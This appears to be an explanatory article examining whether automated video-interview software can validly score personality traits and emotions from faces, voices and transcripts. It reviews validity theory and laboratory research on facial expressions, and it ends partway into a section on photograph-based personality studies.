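# Can machines judge people's traits from their faces and voices? The evidence on validity

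## How machines score candidates from video, and what makes a score valid

In an automated video interview (AVI), a job candidate records answers to set questions in front of a webcam. A computer model scores the answers, and the employer receives scores for qualities such as conscientiousness, composure or problem solving. Psychologists call these qualities constructs, which people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe them directly. Research on AVIs has concentrated on the Big Five personality traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and openness. A score is valid if it measures the quality it is named after, and psychologists developed most of the tools for testing this decades before such software existed.

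Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, describes an industry built on the premise that people are poor at predicting who will do a job well. Vendors offered better screening tools, most recently ones using AI. HireVue, one of the leading sellers, claimed to measure candidates' "cognitive ability," "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", according to EPIC (2021), the privacy group that filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January. By then, its platform had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to Maurer (2021) in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*.

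AI interviews are now common. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries in 2026. It found that 52% of employers were already running structured AI interviews, and 73% were either running them or planning to start within a year, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse also found that 47% of UK job seekers had already been interviewed by an AI, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026).

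Those figures cover interviews, and conducting an interview is different from scoring one. Some software asks the questions, records the answers and leaves the judging to a recruiter who watches later. Other software scores a finished recording, whoever asked the questions. A product can do both, and Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI-generated scores before any candidate advances or is rejected. But in early 2021 only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring, Kahn reports, and the rest had people review the videos. The 2026 polls do not separate the two uses, so they give only a rough idea of how many candidates a machine scores, and an even rougher idea of how many get a score that depends on their face or voice.

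### From a recorded answer to a trait score

Take a candidate who records a two-minute answer about a long project she once managed. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, put a question like this to students in order to draw out conscientiousness, and they document each step from the recording to the score. (They pooled all of a person's answers before scoring, but the steps are the same for one.)

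Speech recognition software first turns the sound into text. The researchers then remove numbers, punctuation and very common words, cut the remaining words to their stems, and count them. If the candidate says "job" five times, she gets a 5 in the column for that word. A word or two-word phrase keeps its column only if it turns up in at least 2% of the interviews. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) adds counts from 70 ready-made word lists, and other columns hold the length of the answer and the share of words longer than six letters. Leutner and Aichholzer (2020), in *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments*, a chapter on HireVue's methods, put the word error rate of the company's transcripts at 17–24%, or roughly one error for every five words.

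A second program, openSMILE, measures the voice's pitch, loudness and small irregularities, the number of voiced segments per second (which tracks speech rate) and the length of unvoiced stretches. Hickman's team took these measurements in 30-second windows, each starting one second after the last, then summarised each measure over the whole interview by its average, spread and distribution shape.

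A third program, OpenFace, analyzes the video images to estimate how strongly each of 19 facial action units is active. Action units are coded movements of particular facial muscles, such as raising the lip corners. OpenFace also estimates how the head turns, nods and tilts. The researchers then measured how similarly each pair of action units behaves during the video, because a smile that also involves the muscles around the eyes may differ from one made with the mouth alone. They chose not to use labels such as "happy" or "angry" because context shapes expression and a stressed candidate may be trying to look calm.

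The answer is now a long row of numbers. HireVue's version of the row had over 6,000 entries in 2020, more than 250 of them from the face. The simplest kind of model turns the row into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. To find the weights, the computer needs a sample of people for whom someone has already supplied the right answer, which machine-learning researchers call the label. It then looks for weights that bring the scores close to the labels. With only a few hundred people and a very long list of features, ordinary regression would fit the accidents of the sample, so Hickman and colleagues used a method called elastic net regression. Leaving aside constant factors, it minimises

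Σ(label − score)² + λ[α Σ|bⱼ| + (1 − α) Σbⱼ²]

The first sum is the error, and the rest is a penalty on large weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the absolute values and the squares. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model, while the squares shrink all the weights without dropping any. To estimate how well the model would predict new people, the researchers split each sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They chose λ and α by a second round of splitting within the nine fitting parts, so that the people in the test part had no influence on the settings.

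A new candidate's recording goes through the same programs, and the fitted weights convert the results into a score, such as 5.4 out of 7 for conscientiousness. The weights can look sensible. In a summary of the study for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), Ion and colleagues note that models from three separate samples gave higher extraversion scores for louder and faster speech and more smiles, and higher conscientiousness scores for longer words and fewer uses of "OK" and "yes". But the fitting doesn't guarantee sensible weights, because any feature that happens to correlate with the labels in the training sample can get a weight, whether or not it has anything to do with the trait.

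Hickman's system uses hand-built features, meaning that people decided in advance which words, sounds and movements to count. A simpler design uses only the transcript. HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because it added so little. Its chief data scientist told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. A candidate's smile or blank stare cannot affect a transcript-only model's score. Her voice can still affect it through the speech recogniser, since Leutner and Aichholzer list a strong accent among the causes of poor transcripts.

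Developers can also use a general language model to score candidates without fitting any weights. The developer writes a prompt that describes the quality, perhaps with a rating scale and some sample answers, attaches the transcript, and asks the model for a number. (Some models also accept the audio or video directly.) This removes the need to collect thousands of labelled interviews, but the score still depends on human judgement, partly through the wording of the prompt and partly through the human writing and ratings that shaped the model during training. The influence of that training is harder to inspect than a table of weights. The developer also still needs an outside measure of the quality to check whether the scores are valid.

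### What the model learns from

Developers have three main choices of label, and each produces a different instrument even if the features and the arithmetic stay the same.

One kind of label is self-report, a person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. Hickman and colleagues used a standard 50-item form in most of their samples. A model trained on these labels learns to predict how people describe themselves. Another kind is the interviewer rating, a trait score from someone who has watched the interview. Hickman's raters were psychology doctoral students for one sample and undergraduate assistants for two others. At least three of them rated each person on a ten-item form, after one or two hours of training. A model trained on these ratings learns to predict the impression a candidate makes on such viewers in a few minutes.

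The remaining choice is to use job performance as the label instead of a trait, such as sales figures, a supervisor's rating, or whether the person was still there after a year. Leutner and Aichholzer describe custom HireVue models for drivers' safety behaviour, telephone sales in hospitality and one-year retention among shop staff. This comes closest to what an employer wants to know. But there is no particular reason to think such a model measures conscientiousness or any other named trait, and if the label is a supervisor's rating, the model is again learning one person's opinion of another.

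How much the choice of label matters depends on how closely the labels agree, which can be measured with a correlation. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (perfect negative) through 0 (none) to 1 (perfect positive). Its square, r², is the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If interview scores correlate .40 with supervisors' ratings, the two share 16% of their variance, and the other 84% of the variance in ratings is left unexplained.

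In Hickman's samples, people's self-reports and the interviewers' ratings of the same people correlated on average .33 for extraversion, .30 for agreeableness, .20 for emotional stability, .15 for openness and .09 for conscientiousness. The two measures therefore shared about 11% of their variance for extraversion and less than 1% for conscientiousness. Even if a model reproduced the interviewers' conscientiousness ratings perfectly, an employer would learn almost nothing from its scores about how the candidates had rated their own conscientiousness, although both measures have the same name.

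Both labels, self-reports and interviewer ratings, can misrepresent the person. People flatter themselves on questionnaires, especially when a job depends on it. Interviewers see only the behaviour that a few questions draw out, and they cannot see worry or curiosity that a candidate keeps inside. Hickman and colleagues describe self-reports as capturing a person's identity and interviewer ratings as capturing their reputation. They expect reputation to be easier for a machine to predict, since the machine and the interviewer work from the same recording.

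Vendors' accounts can be unclear about this. Leutner and Aichholzer list nine video-scored competencies, from adaptability to willingness to learn, and the benchmark for all nine is expert ratings of video interviews. Yet they write that the label is usually the result of a traditional assessment, which suggests a test or a questionnaire. Elsewhere in the chapter, they acknowledge that observers' ratings of personality may reflect a person's age, attractiveness or gender.

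### The evidence a score needs

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same person the same score on another occasion or with another version. Hickman's team had 99 students answer the same questions twice, about two weeks apart on average, and correlated the two sets of machine scores. They also compared the first-occasion scores from one model with the second-occasion scores from a model built on a different sample. This is a harder test because both the day and the model change. Machine scores don't have to be very reliable to match ordinary interviews. The researchers cite a study in which human interviews a year apart correlated only .26 to .35, whereas personality questionnaires reach .63 or more over six years.

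A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model that rated conscientiousness by the brightness of the room would give consistent scores to anyone who always sat at the same desk.

Convergent evidence is a score's correlation with other measures of the same construct. A valid video score for conscientiousness should correlate with questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and with ratings by colleagues who have seen the person meet or miss deadlines. A correlation is stronger evidence the more the two measures differ in method. If a model agrees with the kind of raters who supplied its labels, it has learned to reproduce their ratings. That agreement is necessary if the raters are the standard, but it doesn't show that their ratings were right.

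Discriminant evidence concerns correlations with measures of different constructs, which should be lower than correlations with measures of the same construct. A candidate's conscientiousness score should not be nearly interchangeable with her extraversion score. When it is, the usual cause is halo, the spread of one general impression into ratings of several traits. For example, an interviewer who warms to a candidate may mark her up on everything. A model fitted to such ratings will reproduce the halo. Hickman's labels may contain some halo. In one student sample, the interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness and emotional stability correlated .45, compared with .24 for the students' self-reports. In the sample of online workers, the correlation was slightly lower for the ratings (.44) than for the self-reports (.53), so halo explains at most part of the correlation between the rated traits.

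Criterion-related validity is a score's correlation with an outcome that matters, such as rated job performance. To test it, a company might score its applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the new hires' sales a year later. Scoring current staff is quicker, but they have less reason than applicants to try to impress. Either result helps show whether the score is useful for that job, but not which quality the score measures.

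### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) brought the term into general use in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They were addressing the problem that many psychological tests can't be checked against an outcome that everyone would accept as the quality itself. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and proposed that it gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of lawful relations that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

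For Cronbach and Meehl, validating a test means drawing predictions from the network and testing them. Their example is a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, but the test might equally measure academic ambition. Other findings narrow the possible interpretations. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A composure score from a video interview would need similar testing. It should agree with colleagues' accounts of how the candidate behaves in a crisis, and it should not change when the candidate moves the camera. Two of the experiments that Cronbach and Meehl recommend suit interviews particularly well. In one, people take the test twice, first told to answer truthfully and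 then told to look good to an employer. The other checks whether coaching raises the score without improving anything else.

They also showed how to estimate rough limits on the share of a score that reflects the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which is not part of creativity as defined. Then at least 16% of the reliable differences in its scores are irrelevant. If it also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, the relevant share is tentatively between 36% and 84%.

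Their paper also applies to labels. They point out that a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity" is not supposed to mean a patient's effect on psychiatrists, and that it may be no better a measure than the test it is meant to check. The same is true of an interviewer's rating of conscientiousness. Yet they thought a measure could become better than the standard first used to judge it. People once judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and early intelligence tests by whether they agreed with teachers, and both later became the better authority. A vendor could hope for the same from a model trained on interviewers' ratings. But the thermometer gained its authority from a body of regular relations that touch could not supply, such as melting points that hardly varied between samples, and closer agreement with touch would not have given it that authority.

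The account is weak because psychology's networks are thin. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged this, and added that people who hold different networks cannot validate a test for one another. If a vendor takes "problem solving" to mean talking fluently about past problems and an employer takes it to mean solving new ones, evidence that satisfies the vendor should not satisfy the employer.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extended validity to cover how people use a score as well as what it means. Messick treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and reasoning support the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, including the consequences of using the score. It is not a property of the test itself. The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing bodies are similar. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes their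 2014 definition of validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations" of scores.

Messick named two main ways a score can go wrong. A measure may leave out important parts of the construct, as when a teamwork score depends on a single anecdote. It may also include construct-irrelevant variance, meaning reliable differences between people that come from something other than the construct. In an interview meant to measure teamwork, a poor microphone or an accent that the transcription software handles badly would make it harder for some candidates to score well, and knowing which phrases the model rewards would make it easier for others. Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to show. Fluent speech contaminates a conscientiousness score, but it may be part of what an employer properly wants to predict for a call-centre job. Messick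 treated a group's disadvantage as a fault in the measurement if contamination causes it, and as a problem of social policy if the score correctly describes a real difference.

Critics have thought this definition too broad. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reduced it to two conditions: the attribute exists, and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They consider correlations, however many, the wrong kind of evidence, and think research should examine how the attribute affects the score. For an interview, that would mean showing how conscientiousness changes what a person says about a past project, how that change survives transcription and counting, and how it affects the score. This requirement is clear but hard to meet. Applied work also tends to assume early on, as Hickman and colleagues openly do, that people have a true standing on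 each of the Big Five traits and that this standing is the causal starting point of everything the camera records. Someone who regards "conscientiousness" as a convenient summary of many habits, with no single cause behind them, will not accept the first condition, that the attribute exists.

In practice the accounts overlap more than the argument between them suggests. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind responses was possibly the most illuminating evidence. But the accounts disagree about some scores. Suppose a video score labeled "conscientiousness" predicts sales because fluent talkers both score high and sell more. Cronbach and Meehl would expect a check against missed deadlines or unfinished work to show that the label was wrong. Messick could accept using the score to fill a sales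 job, given evidence about the consequences, while rejecting its name. Borsboom and colleagues would not consider the score a valid measure of conscientiousness, however well it predicted sales, because differences in something else produced it.

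## Laboratory studies of whether faces and voices show what people feel

Scoring a candidate's traits from their face or voice requires a regular link between something inside the person and something a camera or microphone can record. Psychologists have studied this link mainly through emotions, because an experimenter can make a volunteer amused or disgusted within minutes but can't make anyone more conscientious. Their studies bear most directly on software intended to read emotions, which EU law now bans at work with narrow exceptions. They also matter for trait scores, since a face-based score for composure seems to depend on people's faces showing whether they are calm or anxious.

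Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, which holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic face, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear, and that an observer can infer the feeling from the face. Barrett is not a neutral judge, because her own theory of emotion predicts that expressions vary a great deal. But two of her co-authors had earlier published research that assumed the common view.

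Judging a feeling from a face is a reverse inference. The observer wants to know the probability that someone is angry given that they are scowling, P(anger | scowl). An experimenter who makes people angry and films them instead estimates the probability that someone scowls given that they are angry, P(scowl | anger).

### Making faces and judging them

In a production study, researchers record what people's faces do during an emotion. In a perception study, they show people faces and ask what the faces express. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, distinguish both kinds of study from the question of accuracy, which is whether observers' judgements match what the person pictured was feeling. A photograph of someone posing anger can't be used to test accuracy, because the poser wasn't angry. It can only show how far observers agree about what an angry face looks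 like.

Much of the best-known evidence comes from posed photographs. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2002 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 87 experiments and more than 22,000 people. Participants matched faces to the expected emotion words far more often than they would have by chance. But in nearly all the experiments they chose from a short list of words, and in only four did they judge spontaneous expressions.

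Asking people to choose from a short list of emotions inflates agreement. Someone who sees a scowl and must pick from happiness, fear, surprise, anger, sadness and disgust will probably pick anger, partly by elimination. When researchers offered other options, participants called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". When participants used their own words, they named the expected emotion with moderate consistency for posed faces and weak consistency for spontaneous ones. Agreement was even lower in some small, remote societies. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called a scowl angry 65% of the time, but they often used the same word for frowning and gasping faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat.

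Professional actors stop producing the standard faces when their instructions don't name an emotion. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study by Barrett and others of 604 photographs of actors playing detailed scenes, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his motorcycle. The actors made many different faces for scenes of the same emotion and similar faces for scenes of different emotions. When volunteers saw a face together with its scene, their ratings depended more on the scene than on the face. Because the faces were acted, the study can't show what angry people do, but it suggests that observers rely heavily on the situation.

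Posed and spontaneous expressions also differ physically. Dawel and colleagues cite patients with neurological damage who can smile on request but don't smile at something pleasant, and others with the opposite problem. Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, found that smiles at comedy clips were smaller and slower than posed smiles. A candidate talking to a webcam probably produces a mixture of the two, and a program that rewards bigger smiles may reward the posed ones.

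### Four tests for a reverse inference

Barrett and colleagues set four tests that a face must pass before anyone can treat it as a sign of a particular emotion.

- **Reliability** here means that people make the face consistently when they have the emotion. (Test developers use the word differently, for getting the same score twice.) Barrett and colleagues count 70–90% as strong support, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak.
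- **Specificity** means that people don't also make the face during other emotions, or when they are confused, in pain or concentrating.
- **Generalizability** means that the pattern holds across studies, situations and populations.
- **Validity** means that there is independent evidence that the person really has the emotion, preferably evidence that doesn't rest on anyone's opinion.

Validity is the hardest to establish because no measurement of the body or brain yet identifies a particular emotion in a way that other laboratories can replicate. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore ask people how they feel, or assume that a sad film makes people sad. They end up measuring agreement between a face and somebody's judgement, which is a version of the labelling problem that developers of video interviews have.

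To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues used an early version of a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the facial expression correlated .32 with the measure of emotion. Barrett and colleagues considered this weak support at best.

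They could not give an overall figure for specificity, because most researchers don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion it is supposed to show. The individual cases they cite are discouraging. The "Duchenne" smile, which lifts the mouth and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, supposedly marks genuine happiness. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 produced it, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In another, 25 of 119 did. Winners' engagement with the audience predicted the smile better than their reported happiness did.

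It is mostly unknown whether people in different cultures make the same facial movements when they feel the same emotion. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society. They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not consistently or exclusively enough for an observer to diagnose the emotion from the face.

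### Weak for diagnosis, large for psychology

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is an updated analysis. In studies that coded the complete expression muscle by muscle, the predicted face appeared in about 13% of cases. Including partial expressions and other coding systems raised the figure to 23%. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression was .30. The links were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

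Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculated that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology. They also argued that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included designs that compare the same person at different moments, and had counted studies of "amusement" in their main analysis of happiness.

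The two sides judge the association by different standards. Witkower and colleagues compare it with other findings in psychology, where a correlation of .30 is good support for a theory. An employer judging someone on a screen, with or without software, needs to know how often the judgment would be right. A correlation of .30 means that the two measures share 9% of their variance. If both follow a bell curve, guessing whether a person feels an emotion more or less than average from whether their expression is stronger or weaker than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dawel and colleagues, who cite both sides of the dispute, accept that the link is better than chance but call it "weak and variable".

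The complaint about within-person studies is fair, because people differ in how expressive they are, and comparing someone with himself or herself removes that difference. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* found that in competitive tennis, for each extra point of feeling that players reported after winning a rally, the odds that two coders both saw a positive expression rose by a factor of 1.95. That would raise a 30% chance to about 46%. This is a substantial effect, but an interview program is usually assessing a candidate for the first time and has no record of how her face looks when she is calm, pleased or annoyed.

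Supporters of the common view also reply that each emotion has its own expression, but people often hide or exaggerate it to suit the occasion. Psychologists call the norms for doing so "display rules", and these may well explain part of the variation. This explanation doesn't help someone scoring interviews, though, because few occasions give people stronger reasons to control their faces than applying for a job.

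### How often a scowl would mean anger

Suppose that a candidate is angry in 5% of the moments of an interview. She scowls in 23% of her angry moments, the pooled figure for full or partial expressions. She also scowls in 10% of her other moments, because she is concentrating, squinting at the screen or trying to remember a date. The 5% and the 10% are guesses for the sake of illustration, and the 23% is an average over six emotions rather than a figure for anger. In 2,000 such moments, the numbers would be:

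| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 23 | 77 | 100 |
| Not angry | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 213 | 1,787 | 2,000 |

Only 23 of the 213 scowls come from anger. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(anger | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.11

The scowl roughly doubles the chance that she is angry, from 5% to 11%. But a program that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. The absence of a scowl lowers the chance only slightly, from 5% to 4.3%.

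Raising reliability alone would not fix this. If she scowled in every angry moment and in 10% of her other moments, a scowl would mean anger only about a third of the time. With reliability at 23%, scowls could appear in no more than 1.2% of her other moments for a scowl to mean anger at least half the time. How often a scowl means anger therefore depends heavily on specificity, which most researchers haven't reported.

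A program can use more than one cue. If the cues were independent and each as informative as the scowl, two would raise the chance of anger to about 22%, and four to about 60%. But cues on the same face are rarely independent. Someone squinting at small print may lower her brows, tighten her eyelids and press her lips together, all for the same reason.

### The case for richer expression

The strongest argument on the other side is that researchers have been looking for too narrow a set of expressions. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Alan Cowen, who trained there and founded the emotion-measurement company Hume AI, think six emotions, each with one facial expression, are far too few. If people express dozens of states through combinations of movements that nobody listed in advance, a study that checks only for six standard faces will miss most of the information.

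Neuroscience News' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Common to Emotional Situations Worldwide* describes a study in which Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google used a neural network to analyse about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries. Keltner saw remarkable similarity in how people around the world express emotion in meaningful situations. This is good evidence that facial expressions vary with the occasion. But the clips don't include people's own reports of what they felt, so the study can't show whether their faces revealed their feelings.

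Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) did collect those accounts in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They used webcams to record people watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and had the viewers choose from 34 emotion words to describe their reactions. Across 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 videos, facial expressions predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of feeling. The facial movements that went with a feeling were similar in North America, Europe and Japan, although many differed in intensity. These results are strong evidence against the idea that faces show only whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

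The main correlations were high, at .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan, but they compare averages. For each video, the researchers used the viewers' average expression to predict their average feelings. Predictions from one person's expression were only modestly accurate. A single American viewer's reaction accounted for 14.5% of the variance in the average expression, and a single Japanese viewer's accounted for 3.1%. If individual quirks are independent of one another, averaging ten American reactions would raise the 14.5% to about 63%, because the quirks cancel out. A film studio that wants to know whether a scene makes audiences laugh can average in this way. A program that scores a job interview has only one candidate's expressions, so that person's quirks are part of what it scores.

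The viewers had also read an instruction to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. Cowen and colleagues added it because people in pilot studies reported suppressing their reactions. The results therefore show what faces can convey when people are trying to express their feelings. Candidates in an interview, by contrast, try to convey confidence and enthusiasm whether or not they feel them.

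### Newer studies of spontaneous expressions

Researchers now have many more recordings of spontaneous expressions. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) reports that people typically classify such expressions correctly 15–65% of the time and software 50–70%. Software does better than one might expect from the 13% and 23% figures, which suggests that it picks up information outside the standard faces. But these rates come from choosing among a few emotions in clips recorded to capture them. An interview contains long stretches without strong emotion, which lowers accuracy, as the scowl example shows.

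In the experiment most like a video interview, *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and tell a true story about each of 22 positive emotions, including pride, determination and interest. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. Software coded their facial movements, and the researchers tested whether any movement was more common for one emotion than across the whole set.

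Five of the 22 emotions, including admiration and awe, had no movement that set them apart. Nine had distinctive movements that did not include smiling, and eight had distinctive smiling. The differences were real but small. People raised their chins in 74% of the determination clips, only 4% more often than in the clips overall. If all 22 emotions were equally common, seeing a raised chin would increase the chance of determination from 4.5% to 4.7%. The largest difference was for amusement, where raised cheeks were 28% more common than average. Seeing them would increase the chance of amusement from 4.5% to 5.8%. Manokara and colleagues point out that positive emotions overlap, and that comparing positive with negative ones would probably produce larger differences. But an employer who wants to tell determination from pride or interest would need to distinguish between positive emotions.

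The team also tested the software that codes the movements. A trained human coder checked 264 of the clips, and the program's coding matched the coder's well enough to use for only 10 of its 25 action units. Because there was only one coder, some of the disagreements could have been human error. Barrett and colleagues had reported a similar problem in 2019. They found that automated coding was over 90% accurate on well-lit, front-facing, posed faces but less than 83% accurate on everyday images. So a program can be wrong about whether a candidate scowled, which is a separate problem from working out why.

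People on video calls may show even less of their negative feelings. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported more anger in the anger condition and more sadness in the sadness condition, but their coded facial anger and sadness did not differ between conditions. Their faces showed about as much joy when they were angry as when they were joyful. In one dataset from *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, people's word choice tended to predict their reported feelings better than facial signs of anger, fear and sadness did. The researchers suggest that people may control their faces more carefully than their language. If so, this could help explain why HireVue found that faces added little once it had the transcript.

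Expressions also vary between people for reasons unrelated to how strongly they feel. *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 review of the neuroscience of producing expressions, describes pronounced differences in response to the same stimulus, both between people and within the same person. *Mismatching Expressions* found, for example, that autistic and non-autistic people differ in how they move particular parts of the face.

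### Voices

Voices raise the same questions as faces, but they may be a better guide to arousal, which in psychology means how alert and physically activated someone is, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Strong arousal changes breathing and tightens muscles in the throat, and speech tends to become higher, louder and faster. Pitch, loudness and speech rate are among the easiest features for software to measure.

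Vocal cues are much less useful for telling which emotion a person feels. Anger, fear and delight can all make a voice higher, louder and faster, while sadness, tiredness and boredom can all make it lower, quieter and slower. Finer features such as roughness, rhythm and how pitch changes may help to separate emotions with similar arousal, but no known vocal feature is unique to one emotion. Even Keltner, a leading defender of the view that emotions have distinctive expressions, has written with Daniel Cordaro that no set of vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion (quoted by Barrett and colleagues).

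Researchers can easily mistake infants' responses to arousal for responses to emotion. In one study, seven-month-olds distinguished sad faces from angry ones only when the faces were paired with voices. Barrett and colleagues note that the infants may have been responding to how energetic the voices were, since angry voices are usually more energetic than sad ones. Tone does carry information about whether something is good or bad. By 14 months, a caregiver's positive or negative tone influences what a child will touch more than the caregiver's face or words do.

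Cowen and colleagues cite several studies showing that adults can distinguish many more emotions than this in voices. But those studies test what listeners perceive. As with photographs, if an actor records a sentence in a "frightened" voice and listeners call it frightened, this shows that they share the actor's idea of how fear sounds. A candidate whose voice rises from fear of failing may sound much like one whose voice rises from love of the subject.

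Voices also differ for reasons unrelated to feeling. Pitch depends on the size of a person's vocal folds, loudness on the distance to the microphone, and speed on how comfortable the person is in the language. A program can't detect that someone is speaking faster than usual without a measure of their usual speed, which a short interview may not provide. The extraversion models in Hickman's study gave higher scores for louder and faster speech, so a reserved candidate who was unusually nervous or excited might have scored as more extraverted than she is.

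### From a feeling to a trait

Even if a program overcame all these difficulties and could detect every moment of anxiety in an interview, it would not have measured emotional stability. Emotional stability is a trait, a tendency that shows up over months and across many situations, while a feeling lasts seconds or minutes and depends on the situation. A candidate may be anxious because she is an anxious person, or because she has two children and lost her job last week. Another candidate may look relaxed because he already has another offer.

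None of these experiments tests whether what people feel at one moment reveals a lasting trait. The researchers compared faces with what people felt at the time, or with what observers thought those people felt. To test the link to traits, they would need to measure the same people's feelings or behaviour on many other occasions, and check whether their expressions during a few minutes of an interview predicted how they usually felt or behaved.

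Each uncertain step weakens the inference from face to trait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that feelings during an interview correlate .40 with the matching trait. If the face reflects the trait only through the feeling, the correlation of .30 between expression and feeling implies a correlation between face and trait of .30 × .40 = .12, which is about 1.4% of the variance.

Observers still readily infer traits from apparent emotional states. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to seem untrustworthy if their facial structure resembles a scowl, even though bone structure is not an expression. Interviewers may make the same inference when they rate candidates, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to do the same.

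The emotion research could lead us to underestimate how much faces and voices reveal about traits. The calculation above assumes that traits affect the face only through feelings, which may be false. Extraverts might smile at strangers out of habit, whatever their mood, and careful people might prepare their answers and speak more evenly. A smile could then be useful evidence that someone is extraverted even if it is poor evidence that she is happy. Testing this requires comparing people's faces and voices directly with measures of their personality.

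## Studies that match photographs and voice recordings to personality

Researchers usually check whether anything in people's photographs or voice recordings correlates with their answers to a personality questionnaire.

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from appearance, began with Greek philosophers such as Aristotle and peaked in the 18th and 19th centuries with Johann Kaspar Lavater and Cesare Lombroso, according to IQ.HSE's *Szondi portraits*. Lombroso believed that criminality was biological and showed in the face and body. Officials in Nazi Germany used skull dimensions, nose shape and eye colour to sort people by race, as Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh recount in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026). Scientists who tested physiognomy in the 20th century rejected it, and Birhane and Andrews (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, regard its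 revival through machine learning as pseudoscience too. The old physiognomists greatly overestimated how much a face reveals, but it may still reveal a little, and some recent studies are large enough to show whether it does.

### What people can tell from a photograph

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, collected results from earlier studies in which strangers rated people's traits from photographs. The table shows how the strangers' ratings correlated with the people's own questionnaire scores. The last two rows are for a neural network that Kachur and colleagues trained.

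| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 photographs, 10 judges each | .24 | −.01 | .06 | .17 | .18 |
| 149 photographs, 24 judges each | .34 | .04 | .16 | .07 | .11 |
| 123 selfies, 8 judges each | .02 | .06 | .10 | .07 | .21 |
| 123 people in a standard pose, 6 judges each | .39 | −.11 | −.03 | .17 | .17 |
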